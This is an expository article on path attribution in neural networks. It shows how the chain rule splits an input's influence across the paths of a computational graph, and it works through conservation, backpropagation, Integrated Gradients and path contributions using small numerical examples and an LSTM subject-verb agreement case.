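# Splitting a Neural Network's Influence Across the Paths of Its Computational Graph, and What the Conserved Total Shows

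## Computational graphs, derivatives and the routes an influence can take

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple operations (additions, multiplications and a few fixed nonlinear functions). Attribution divides the credit for an output among the parts of the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines it formally. Given a network $F$, an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and a reference input $x'$, an attribution is a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction $F(x)$. The $x_i$ are pixels for an image classifier, and words or the numbers that encode them for a language model.

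An input usually reaches the output by many routes, and path attribution scores each route separately. *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) proposed the method for a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time. Later that year, *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extended it to BERT, a model that fills in blanked-out words. Both papers start by representing the network as a graph.

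### A network drawn as a graph

A computational graph has a node for each quantity the network computes, and an arrow, or edge, from each quantity to every quantity that depends on it directly. The graph is directed and acyclic, which means that following the arrows never leads back to the same node. In the notation of Lu and colleagues, a node $n$ with direct inputs $n_1, \dots, n_m$ has the value $n(x) = f_n(n_1(x), \dots, n_m(x))$, where $f_n$ is the operation at that node. A recurrent network applies the same operations to word after word, and its graph is acyclic once every time step has its own nodes. The standard programming frameworks, PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, are built on graphs of this kind (*Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming*, 2026).

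Take a network with two inputs, $x$ and $z$, and three operations:

$$u = 3x, \qquad v = x - z, \qquad y = u - 2v.$$

The graph has five nodes and five edges. A path is a sequence of connected edges from an input node to the output node. There are two paths from $x$, $x \to u \to y$ and $x \to v \to y$, and only one from $z$, $z \to v \to y$.

Each edge has a derivative, the rate at which the node at its head changes when the node at its tail changes slightly and the head's other direct inputs stay fixed. The derivatives are 3 on $x \to u$, 1 on $x \to v$, −1 on $z \to v$, 1 on $u \to y$ and −2 on $v \to y$. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives along each path from an input to the output and adds the products. This gives $x$ an influence of $3 - 2 = 1$ on the output and $z$ an influence of $(-1)(-2) = 2$.

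In a real network, a node usually holds a vector, and the edge between two nodes then carries a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, with a row for each number in the receiving node and a column for each number in the sending one. The recurrent network that Lu and colleagues studied has hidden vectors of 650 numbers, so an edge between two of them can carry 422,500 derivatives. But many of the network's operations act on each number separately. In these operations, the seventh entry of the output, for example, depends only on the seventh entry of the input, so all off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian are zero.

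The analyst chooses how finely to draw the graph. A node can be a whole vector or just one of its 650 entries. Lu and colleagues tried both and observed that the choice changes which paths exist and how large their individual scores are, but not what the model computes. For BERT, they drew both a coarse graph, with one node per word per layer, and a finer one that also shows the parts inside each layer.

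### What a score for each input leaves open

Multiplying out the small network gives $y = 3x - 2(x - z) = x + 2z$. Another network could compute $x + 2z$ directly, with a single edge from each input and no $v$. Both networks have the same output for every input and the same derivatives with respect to $x$ and $z$. But in the first network, the influence of $x$ is the sum of 3 along one route and −2 along the other, so holding $v$ constant triples it from 1 to 3.

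Input attribution cannot show this difference, and on one influential view it should not. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed an axiom, implementation invariance, which requires two networks with equal outputs on all inputs to receive identical attributions. This is reasonable for their purpose, because training can settle on either of two sets of parameters that yield the same function, and it would be odd if the credit for a prediction depended on which. But someone who wants to know how the network does its task needs the information that the axiom rules out. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, makes a similar distinction between which features matter for a prediction, which input scores indicate, and how the model uses them, which the scores do not necessarily show.

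Standard methods for computing derivatives also discard the routes. *Randomized Automatic Differentiation* (2020) describes all such methods as ways of eliminating the intermediate variables from the graph. Once all of these are eliminated, only direct edges from inputs to outputs remain, each with its total derivative. Path attribution keeps the intermediate nodes. This brings it close to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of networks, where researchers usually look for a circuit, which is a subgraph of the computational graph whose components together produce some behaviour.

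### The parts of LSTMs and transformers

The simplest nonlinear part is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the small network had $v = \text{ReLU}(x - z)$. At $x = 2$, $z = 1$, the ReLU changes nothing, so the edge $x \to v$ still has derivative 1. At $x = 1$, $z = 2$, that derivative is 0, so $x$ has no influence through $v$ and its total influence is 3. Edge derivatives therefore depend on the input, and a path that carries a lot of influence for one sentence may carry none for another.

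The LSTM (long short-term memory) is the recurrent network of the 2020 paper. It keeps a memory vector, the cell state $c_t$, which it updates at each word $t$:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

The sign $\odot$ means multiplication element by element. The forget gate $f_t$, input gate $i_t$ and output gate $o_t$ contain numbers between 0 and 1. The candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ holds new content as numbers between −1 and 1, and the hidden state $h_t$ goes to the next layer and the next time step. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) explains that a gate at one lets everything through and a gate at zero lets nothing through. The derivative along the direct edge from $c_{t-1}$ to $c_t$ is $f_t$, so an influence can travel through the cell state across many words and hardly shrink if the forget gates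 are near one. The gates depend on the current word and the previous hidden state. Each product in the formula therefore has two incoming edges, and a word can affect the output by changing a stored value or the gate that scales it.

Today's language models are mostly transformers, which keep a vector for every word (strictly, for every token, a word or piece of a word) and let the vectors exchange information through attention. In the formula of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017),

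$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

the network computes a query, a key and a value from each word's vector. The match between one word's query and another's key gives a raw score, $d_k$ being the length of the key vectors. The softmax exponentiates the raw scores and divides by their sum, which produces positive weights that add up to one; the result is the weighted sum of the values. Because of the fixed total, a larger weight on one word means smaller weights on the rest. A layer runs several such attention heads side by side. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, separate two things in a head, the weights that determine which words it takes information from and the matrices that determine what it takes. As with the LSTM's gates, a word has a way in through either.

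After attention comes a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which treats each word's vector separately: a linear map, a nonlinearity such as ReLU, and a second linear map. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. The network adds the block's output to the block's input, and the edge that carries the input past the block unchanged is a skip connection, with the identity matrix as its derivative. In the account of the textbook-style review *Machine Learning* (2025), these connections stand in for the gated units that keep derivatives from vanishing in recurrent networks. Elhage and colleagues named the running total the residual stream. Written out for layer $\ell$, it is

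$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

the word's original embedding (its initial vector) plus everything the attention and MLP blocks have added so far. At every block, then, a path can go through or go past.

Layer normalization complicates this simple sum. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their spread, and because the divisor depends on all the entries, changing one alters the others. Elhage and colleagues leave normalization out of their formulas, reasoning that it can be merged into the neighbouring weights up to a variable scaling. Barez and colleagues similarly treat it as approximately a linear map plus a constant for a fixed input. The input must be fixed because the scale changes with it.

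### The boys behind the tree

Given the text "the boys behind the tree", a language model scores every word in its vocabulary as a possible next word. The verb should be "run", to agree with "boys", but the nearer noun, "tree", is singular and favours "runs". Linguists call such an intervening noun an attractor.

Explaining the model's choice requires a single value that measures it, called the quantity of interest. Lu and colleagues used the score of "run" minus the score of "runs". This difference is positive when the model prefers the right form, and it doesn't change when both scores rise equally. They also considered comparing the scores of all words with the right grammatical number to those of all words with the wrong one, but this made no meaningful difference to their results in preliminary experiments.

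An attribution also needs a baseline, a reference input to compare with. Sundararajan and colleagues justify it by the way people assign blame, comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For images, they use an all-black picture. Lu and colleagues wanted to remove only plurality, so they used the midpoint between the embeddings of "boy" and "boys". This point corresponds to no English word, but they interpret it as a number-neutral version of the noun. If the quantity of interest is 3 for the real sentence and 1 for the neutral one, the plural is responsible for a change of 2, which the attribution has to divide up. In the BERT paper, Lu and colleagues instead used the embedding of the marker for a blanked-out word, reasoning that it carries no information.

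Derivatives describe the network as it runs, while ablation and patching change its internal values. Ablation replaces a value with zero or with its average over many sentences, and the experimenter measures how the quantity of interest changes. Zero is risky in an LSTM because it closes a gate completely, so Lu and colleagues used averages. Patching takes the replacement from a second input. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the experimenter runs the model on a clean input, overwrites a component's value with the one it takes on a contrasting "corrupt" input, and measures how much the output changes. Here the corrupt input would be "the boy behind the tree". If overwriting one node is enough to make the model favour "runs", that node matters for the number of the verb in this sentence.

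The example also shows why researchers wanted path scores. Because the number of "boys" influences the number of the verb, we can conclude that the LSTM takes account of agreement somehow, but not whether it uses a general rule or a collection of statistical patterns. Lu and colleagues hoped the routes of influence would distinguish the two, because a general rule might use the same route whatever words stand between subject and verb.

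### The conservation requirement

Before giving any formula for the score of a path, Lu and colleagues posited that in any natural decomposition, the influences of all the paths from an input to the output should sum to that input's influence on the quantity of interest. They called this condition conservation. They then observed that the chain rule "offers one such natural decomposition" and adopted it.

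Conservation is closely related to the completeness property of Sundararajan and colleagues, which requires the scores of all the inputs to add up to the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at the baseline. Conservation applies when one input's score is then divided among its paths.

The chain rule's sum over paths is a theorem, but the 2020 paper assumes, without deriving it, that a good explanation must have such a sum. The premise is attractive because it means that no influence is left out or counted twice. It is also weak, because many different splits satisfy it. In the small network, the chain rule splits the influence of $x$ into 3 and −2, but a split into ½ and ½ also adds up to 1, as does one that gives everything to the route through $u$. The decision to put a derivative on every edge singles out 3 and −2.

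An equal split ignores the network's operations, but other alternatives take them into account. *DeltaTrace* (2026), a method for language models, compares two runs of a network. For each one-variable nonlinear function, it replaces the derivative with the slope between the two observed values, $(f(u_1) - f(u_0))/(u_1 - u_0)$. For a ReLU whose input rises from −1 to 1, the slope is ½, whereas the derivative at the end point is 1. The paper proves that these contributions also preserve their total through the graph, so more than one decomposition has this property.

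### Two meanings of "path"

In most of the attribution literature, a "path" is a curve through the space of inputs, not a route through a computational graph. The "path methods" of Sundararajan and colleagues accumulate the network's derivatives along a smooth curve from the baseline $\gamma(0) = x'$ to the actual input $\gamma(1) = x$. Different curves give different attributions, and the straight line gives their own method, Integrated Gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of the field, still defines path-based attribution by such curves, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews a family of them, including one that goes from baseline to image by gradually removing blur.

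A point on one of these curves is an entire input, such as a photograph at half brightness, while a node on a path through a computational graph is a quantity inside the network. From here on, "path" means only a route through the graph, and "integration line" means the straight line from baseline to input. Lu and colleagues use both. They evaluate the derivatives along each path at many points on the integration line between the number-neutral sentence and the real one, and average the results.

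## The chain rule as a sum over paths

The formula behind the split of Lu and colleagues dates from 1974, when Friedrich Bauer published it in a paper on rounding error. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, credit him with it and call the routes it adds up Bauer paths. For an input $x$ and an output $y$ it reads

$$\frac{dy}{dx} = \sum_{p \,:\, x \to \cdots \to y} \;\; \prod_{(u \to v)\, \in\, p} \frac{\partial v}{\partial u}.$$

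The product runs over the edges of each path $p$. Here $\partial v/\partial u$ is an edge derivative, while $dy/dx$ is the total derivative, which includes every path from $x$ to $y$. Lu and colleagues write $\partial$ for both, as many papers do, but the two can differ even for the same pair of nodes.

A small network with a multiplication in it will serve as the example from here on:

$$a = 2x, \qquad b = x + 1, \qquad y = ab + x.$$

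At $x = 2$ the values are $a = 4$, $b = 3$ and $y = 14$. The derivative of $ab$ with respect to $a$ is $b$, so the edge $a \to y$ has derivative 3. Likewise, the edge $b \to y$ has derivative 4. There are three paths from $x$ to $y$.

| Path | Edge derivatives | Path influence |
|---|---|---|
| $x \to a \to y$ | 2 and 3 | 6 |
| $x \to b \to y$ | 1 and 4 | 4 |
| $x \to y$ | 1 | 1 |

The influences add up to 11. Multiplying out the network gives $y = 2x^2 + 3x$, whose derivative $4x + 3$ is also 11 at $x = 2$. This total derivative differs from the derivative of the direct edge from $x$ to $y$, which is 1.

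As with the ReLU, the split depends on the input. At $x = 0$, where $a$ is zero, the three influences are 2, 0 and 1. Lu and colleagues average each path's influence over several inputs. These averages still add up to the average total influence, because averaging is linear.

### Proof along the order of computation

Because the graph is acyclic, we can list its nodes so that each one comes after its direct inputs. We want to prove that for every node $v$, $dv/dx$ equals the sum, over all paths from $x$ to $v$, of the product of the edge derivatives along each path.

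For $x$ itself, the derivative is 1. The only path from $x$ to $x$ is the empty one, and a product with no factors equals 1 by convention. Any other input node has derivative 0 with respect to $x$, and no path leads to it from $x$, so the sum over paths is also 0.

Now take a later node $v$ with direct inputs $u_1, \dots, u_m$, and suppose that the claim holds for every node before it. The ordinary chain rule goes one step back:

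$$\frac{dv}{dx} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\partial v}{\partial u_i}\,\frac{du_i}{dx}.$$

By assumption, each $du_i/dx$ is a sum over the paths from $x$ to $u_i$. Multiplying it by $\partial v/\partial u_i$ adds the edge $u_i \to v$ to the end of each of those paths. Every path from $x$ to $v$ has exactly one last edge, so the right-hand side contains each path exactly once. The claim therefore holds for $v$ and, by induction, for $y$.

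The review *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) presents the one-step equation as the practical alternative to listing all the paths, because a program can apply the equation to each node as soon as it has computed that node's value.

Edelman, Akyürek and Wang (2023), in *Backpropagation through Back Substitution with a Backslash*, reach the same sum with linear algebra. Put the edge derivatives in a matrix $A$, with the derivative on the edge from node $i$ to node $j$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and zero where there is no edge. For the example, with the nodes in the order $x, a, b, y$,

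$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 4 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 10 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^3 = 0.$$

The top right entry of $A$ is the direct path's influence, 1. The top right entry of $A^2$ is $2 \cdot 3 + 1 \cdot 4 = 10$, the sum over the paths with two edges. Each entry of $A^k$ sums over the paths with $k$ edges between two nodes, so $A^k$ is zero once $k$ exceeds the length of the longest path. The series $I + A + A^2 + \cdots$ therefore has finitely many nonzero terms. It equals $(I - A)^{-1}$, whose entries are the path sums for every pair of nodes.

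### Scores for nodes and edges

In the example, each path has its own edges. Real networks share them heavily. To get some sharing, feed $y$ into a second copy of the same operations:

$$c = 2y, \qquad d = y + 1, \qquad z = cd + y.$$

With $y = 14$, the three paths from $y$ to $z$ have influences 30, 28 and 1, which sum to 59. Each of the three paths from $x$ to $y$ can continue along any of these three, so there are nine paths from $x$ to $z$, and their influences sum to $11 \times 59 = 649$.

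The score of a node is the sum of the influences of all the paths through it. Three paths go through $a$, with influences $6 \times 30$, $6 \times 28$ and $6 \times 1$, so its score is 354. The shortcut is to take out the common factor: $6 \times 59$. This works for any node $n$, because a path through $n$ is a path from $x$ to $n$ followed by a path from $n$ to the output, and any such pair makes a path. For the output $z$,

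$$\text{score}(n) = \frac{dn}{dx}\cdot\frac{dz}{dn}, \qquad \text{score}(u \to v) = \frac{du}{dx}\cdot\frac{\partial v}{\partial u}\cdot\frac{dz}{dv}.$$

The score of an edge includes the derivative on the edge and everything before and after it. For $c \to z$, the score is $22 \times 15 = 330$, where 22 is the influence of $x$ on $c$.

At an intermediate node such as $y$, the scores of the incoming edges and the scores of the outgoing edges have the same sum, like electric current at a junction, because each path through the node enters once and leaves once. More generally, if the nodes are divided into two groups, with the input in one and the output in the other, and no edge leads from the output's group back to the input's, then every path crosses between the groups exactly once. The scores of the crossing edges therefore add up to the total. In the longer network, the edges just after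 $x$ have scores of 354, 236 and 59, and the edges just before $z$ have scores of 330, 308 and 11. Both sets add up to 649.

The condition about edges leading back is necessary. Suppose $b$ in the first network also depended on $a$. Removing the edges $x \to a$, $b \to y$ and $x \to y$ would still separate $x$ from $y$, but the new path $x \to a \to b \to y$ contains two of these edges, so adding up the three edges' scores would count that path twice.

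Adding up node scores takes more care than adding up edge scores. The scores of $a$ and $b$ add up to 590, not 649, because the direct edge from $x$ to $y$ bypasses both nodes. In a transformer, adding up the scores of the blocks in one layer without the skip connections also leaves out paths. Adding up the scores of nodes in successive layers can instead count the same path several times.

### Trained and random networks

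The proof requires an acyclic graph and operations that are differentiable at the values they receive. It doesn't depend on what the network has learned. We can see this by replacing the coefficients in the example with arbitrary ones, such as $a = -5x$, $b = 0.3x + 1$ and $y = ab + 7x$. At $x = 2$ the three influences are −8, −3 and 7. Their sum is −4, which equals the derivative of $y = -1.5x^2 + 2x$ at that point.

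The path influences of "boys" on the choice between "run" and "runs" therefore add up exactly to the derivative in an LSTM with random weights, just as they do in a trained one. The exact total is not evidence that the network has learned agreement or that any path has a meaning. For such evidence, Lu and colleagues have to look at how the influence is spread over the paths and what happens when they intervene on the network. The total is still useful for checking the software. If the path influences do not add up to the derivative, apart from rounding, then a path is missing or an edge derivative is wrong.

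Differentiability can fail at isolated points. The function $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$ everywhere, so its derivative is 1, but neither ReLU has a derivative at $x = 0$. Programming frameworks usually substitute 0 for each missing derivative, which gives both paths an influence of 0 and a total of 0 instead of 1. The input to a ReLU is seldom exactly zero, so this rarely matters in practice.

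### When the nodes are vectors

When the nodes are vectors, each edge has a Jacobian matrix, and the formula becomes a sum of matrix products, one for each path. If the Jacobians along a path are $J_1, J_2, \dots, J_K$ in the order of computation, their product is $J_K \cdots J_2 J_1$.

Unlike numbers, matrices do not in general commute. Let $S$ swap the two entries of a vector and let $D$ set the second entry to zero:

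$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If $D$ comes first and $S$ second, a small change in the first entry survives and ends up in the second entry. If $S$ comes first, it moves the change to the second entry, where $D$ deletes it. *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System* (Boughammoura, 2026) points out that matrices also differ from ordinary numbers in that two nonzero matrices can have a product of zero. A vector path can therefore carry no influence even when every edge on it has a nonzero Jacobian. This happens when the first edge passes on only one part of the vector and the next responds only to another.

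To get a single score from a path's matrix, the analyst has to choose a direction $d$ in which the input changes and a quantity of interest $q$. With $g$ as the gradient of $q$ with respect to the output vector, the path's influence is

$$g^\top J_K \cdots J_2 J_1\, d.$$

For "the boys behind the tree", $d$ can be the difference between the embedding of "boys" and its number-neutral version. If the model computes its word scores with a linear map from the last hidden state, $g$ is the difference between the weights for "run" and those for "runs". Every path gets the same $g$ and the same $d$, so the paths' contributions still add up to the total.

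Which paths are important depends on both choices. If one path passes on only the first entry of a two-number vector and another only the second, the first path carries all of the effect of changing the first entry and none of the effect of changing the second. In a language model, the paths that carry the plural of "boys" may differ from those that carry the fact that boys are people. Scoring each path by the size of its matrix would avoid both choices, but the sizes do not generally add up to the size of the total. Two paths with matrices $I$ and $-I$ cancel completely, although each matrix has a positive size.

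One vector path also contains many paths between single numbers. In an example from *Randomized Automatic Differentiation*, a number feeds a chain of three vectors, each with three entries, and the last vector feeds the output. This vector path contains $3^3 = 27$ paths between single numbers. We can pick out one of them by inserting, between each pair of neighbouring Jacobians, a matrix that keeps one entry of the vector and sets the others to zero. Each vector has three such matrices, which add up to the identity, so summing the products over all 27 combinations gives back the original product. The influences of the 27 paths therefore sum to that of the vector path.

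A plain layered network with one node per layer has only one path, which has all the influence, so there is nothing to split. Boughammoura calls this single-path collapse. To split the influence in such a network, the analyst has to draw parts of the vectors as separate nodes. Skip connections also prevent the collapse, because they add paths. Boughammoura's five-layer example connects each layer to every later one, which gives eight paths from the first layer to the fifth, and each further layer would double the number.

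### Backpropagation

Networks learn from derivatives, which training programs compute by backpropagation. This algorithm produces the sum in Bauer's formula without going through the paths one at a time. It first runs the network and stores the values, then works backwards from the output and gives each node $n$ the derivative $dy/dn$. The rule for each step appears in the University of Edinburgh's *Backpropagation of Derivatives*, a set of course notes: when a computation uses a quantity several times, add up its effects through each of the values computed directly from it. As an equation,

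$$\frac{dy}{du} = \sum_{v \,:\, u \to v} \frac{dy}{dv}\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial u}.$$

In the example, $y$ starts with 1. The edges into $y$ then give 3 for $a$ and 4 for $b$, and the total for $x$ is $2 \cdot 3 + 1 \cdot 4 + 1 \cdot 1 = 11$. The algorithm uses each edge once.

The savings come from shared stretches of path. In the longer network, all nine paths go through $y$, and the algorithm computes the derivative from $y$ to $z$, 59, only once. It then multiplies $59$ by the influences from $x$ to $y$, where a direct calculation would work out nine products and add them. The two results agree because multiplication distributes over addition:

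$$(30 + 28 + 1)(6 + 4 + 1) = 30\cdot 6 + 30 \cdot 4 + \cdots + 1 \cdot 1.$$

Twenty copies of the example graph connected in a row have 100 edges and $3^{20}$ paths, about 3.5 billion, but backpropagation needs only 100 multiplications. As Du and colleagues note, its running time is linear in the number of edges, whereas the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the graph.

The one-step equation in the proof also merges paths, but it works forwards from the input. Edelman and colleagues show that working forwards and working backwards correspond to two ways of bracketing the same matrix product. When the nodes are vectors, the forward calculation starts from the input direction $d$ and the backward calculation starts from the gradient $g$, so each step multiplies a matrix by a vector. For vectors of 650 numbers and full Jacobians, this takes 422,500 multiplications per edge,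 while multiplying two of the matrices together takes about 275 million.

The backward method is usually better for a network with many inputs and one quantity of interest, because a single pass gives the derivatives with respect to all of the inputs. Edelman and colleagues count the multiplications for a simple model of a layered network, in which $n$ parameters feed into a single chain at successive points. The forward method needs $n(n-1)/2$ multiplications and the backward method needs $2n - 3$, which for 100 parameters comes to 4,950 and 197. Some other orders of multiplication are more efficient when there are several outputs. Naumann calls finding the most efficient order the optimal Jacobian accumulation problem. It is NP-complete, according to *Randomized Automatic Differentiation*, so no fast general method is known.

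One forward pass and one backward pass give $dn/dx$ and $dy/dn$ for every node, and so the score of every node and edge. They do not give the influence of each path. After a backward pass, the number stored at $x$ is 11, and it would also be 11 if the three paths had influences of 600, −590 and 1. Du and colleagues point out that the gradient in general is an aggregate, which leaves out, for instance, whether a few paths dominate the rest.

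A small random sample of the paths is a poor substitute for the full list. *Randomized Automatic Differentiation* tries sampling paths to save memory in training. With suitable rescaling, the estimates are right on average, but when paths overlap as densely as they do in neural networks, the variance of the estimates can grow exponentially with depth. In the paper's first attempts, this prevented training from converging. Computing the influence of a given path takes only one multiplication per edge, but it is hard to know which of the 3.5 billion paths to compute.

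## From local sensitivity to a share of the output

In the running example, the path influences at $x = 2$ are 6, 4 and 1. They describe small changes. If $x$ rises by 0.01, $y$ rises by about 0.11, and about 0.06 of this comes through $a$. To explain the output itself, we need numbers that add up to its value, 14.

In a linear model, each feature's share of the output is its coefficient times its value, and Sundararajan and colleagues note that practitioners regularly inspect these products. The obvious extension to a network is to multiply derivatives by inputs. In the example, this turns the path influences into 12, 8 and 2. These add up to 22, which is 8 more than the output.

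### Derivative times input

Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions explains the surplus. A function $F$ is homogeneous of degree $k$ if scaling its whole input by any $\lambda > 0$ scales its output by $\lambda^k$:

$$F(\lambda x) = \lambda^k F(x).$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $\lambda$ and then setting $\lambda = 1$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = k\,F(x).$$

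The products therefore add up to the output if the degree is one. In the example, $y = 2x^2 + 3x$. At $x = 2$, the quadratic term is 8 and counts twice, while the linear term is 6 and counts once, so the total is $16 + 6 = 22$. The quadratic term comes from multiplying $a$ and $b$, and any product of two linear terms counts twice.

A ReLU network without biases (the constants a layer adds to its weighted sums) has degree one. Doubling its input doubles every value inside it, because $\text{ReLU}(2u) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(u)$. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, remove the biases from ordinary networks and report that this has a surprisingly minor effect on accuracy in two applications.

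With a bias, the total can be far from the output. At $x = 1.1$, $\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$ is 0.1, but the derivative times the input is 1.1. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2019) calls this kind of error overshooting. The missing −1 comes from the bias. If we treat the bias as a second input with value −1 and derivative 1, the two products add up to 0.1.

Normalization has degree zero. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread turns the vector $(3, 1)$ into $(1, -1)$, and it does the same to $(6, 2)$. By Euler's theorem, the products at its input then add up to zero. In practice, programmers add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, prove that the total then shrinks by the factor

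$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \text{Var}[x]} = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \text{Var}[x]}$$

as it passes backwards through the normalization. For a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.00001$, about one part in 100,000 is left. If a transformer normalizes its last vector just before scoring the words, the products for the entries of that vector add up to almost nothing, however strongly the model prefers "run" to "runs".

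Attention also changes the total. A word's vector enters a head's output as a value, which has degree one, and also affects the attention weights. Under simplifying assumptions, Ali and colleagues find that the weights add a term equal to twice the covariance between the raw scores and the vectors they weight, multiplied by the output's derivative. The factor of two is Euler's $k$ again, since a raw score is the product of a query and a key. The term is zero if the scores and vectors are uncorrelated, but Ali and colleagues think this is unlikely because the network computes the scores from the same vectors.

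### Saturation

Derivative times input can also miss an input completely. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, and so is derivative times input. Yet without $x$ the output would be 0 instead of 1.

This is saturation, and it is common in classifiers. Once the softmax gives one class a probability near 1, small changes in the input hardly change that probability. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) therefore explains the scores before the softmax. This avoids saturation in the softmax but not inside the network, such as in an LSTM gate that is already almost fully open.

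Checking conservation does not reveal the problem. If every path uses the last edge before the output and that edge has a derivative of zero, every path has zero influence, and the influences still add up to the total, which is also zero.

### Integrated gradients

The derivative at the end point describes only the last bit of the way from the baseline to the input. Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, uses the derivatives along the whole integration line. For a baseline $x'$, the points on the line are $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. Let $g(\alpha)$ be the output at each point. By the fundamental theorem of calculus and the chain rule,

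$$F(x) - F(x') = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

Each term on the right is the score of one input, which is the input's change from the baseline times the average derivative along the line. The equation is the completeness property. In the saturation example with baseline 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is ½. The change in $x$ is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the change in the output.

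The output must be continuous, because a function that jumps from 0 to 1 has a derivative of zero on both sides of the jump. Networks made of ReLUs, sigmoids and the usual pooling operations are continuous. Other curves would give the same total, and the case for the straight line rests on axioms. Lundstrom (2023) reworked these axioms in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* after others had found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims.

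If a function is homogeneous of degree $k$ and the baseline is zero, the derivative at $\alpha x$ is $\alpha^{k-1}$ times the derivative at $x$, and the average of $\alpha^{k-1}$ over the line is $1/k$. Hesse and colleagues use this to show that Integrated Gradients equals the derivative times the input, divided by $k$, so a ReLU network without biases needs only one backward pass.

### Path contributions

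The chain rule holds at every point of the line, so we can split the derivative there into paths before averaging. For an input $x$ and a path $p$ from it, the path contribution is

$$C_p = (x - x')\int_0^1 \prod_{(u \to v)\,\in\,p} \frac{\partial v}{\partial u}\,d\alpha,$$

with every edge derivative evaluated at the point $\alpha$ on the line. In the running example with baseline 0, the influences of the three paths at a general $x$ are $2(x + 1)$, $2x$ and 1.

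| Path | Influence at $x = 2$ | Times input | Average influence from 0 to 2 | Path contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x \to a \to y$ | 6 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| $x \to b \to y$ | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| $x \to y$ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 22 | 7 | 14 |

Scaling the products down until they add up to 14 would give a different answer, about 7.6, 5.1 and 1.3. The direct path is linear, so its 2 was already correct, and the whole surplus of 8 came from the multiplication. The product $ab = 2x^2 + 2x$ is 12 at $x = 2$. Integration divides its quadratic part, 8, equally between the paths through $a$ and $b$. The remaining 4 goes only to the path through $a$, because it comes from multiplying $a$ by the constant 1 in $b = x + 1$.

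In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) derive this formula in the same order, starting from the change in the output, then applying completeness and expanding the derivative into paths. They describe the result as mathematically equivalent to the influence paths of 2020. They add a system for grouping paths. The contribution of an edge, a neuron or a larger subnetwork is the sum over the paths in it, and the groups' contributions add up to the change in the output however we partition the paths.

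### Which inputs to average over

The 2020 definitions are more general, because they leave the choice of inputs to the analyst. They build on distributional influence, a measure from Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. For a quantity of interest $q$ and a distribution $D$ of inputs, it is the average derivative

$$\chi(q, D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\frac{\partial q}{\partial x}(x)\right].$$

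Lu and colleagues split it with the chain rule. The influence of a path $p$ is

$$\chi_p = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\prod_{(u \to v)\,\in\,p} \frac{\partial v}{\partial u}(x)\right].$$

Conservation holds for every $D$, but the total depends on $D$, as the example shows.

| Inputs | Through $a$ | Through $b$ | Direct | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The single point 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
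| A Gaussian centred on 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| The line from 0 to 2, uniformly | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| A dataset with the values 2, 4 and 6 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 19 |

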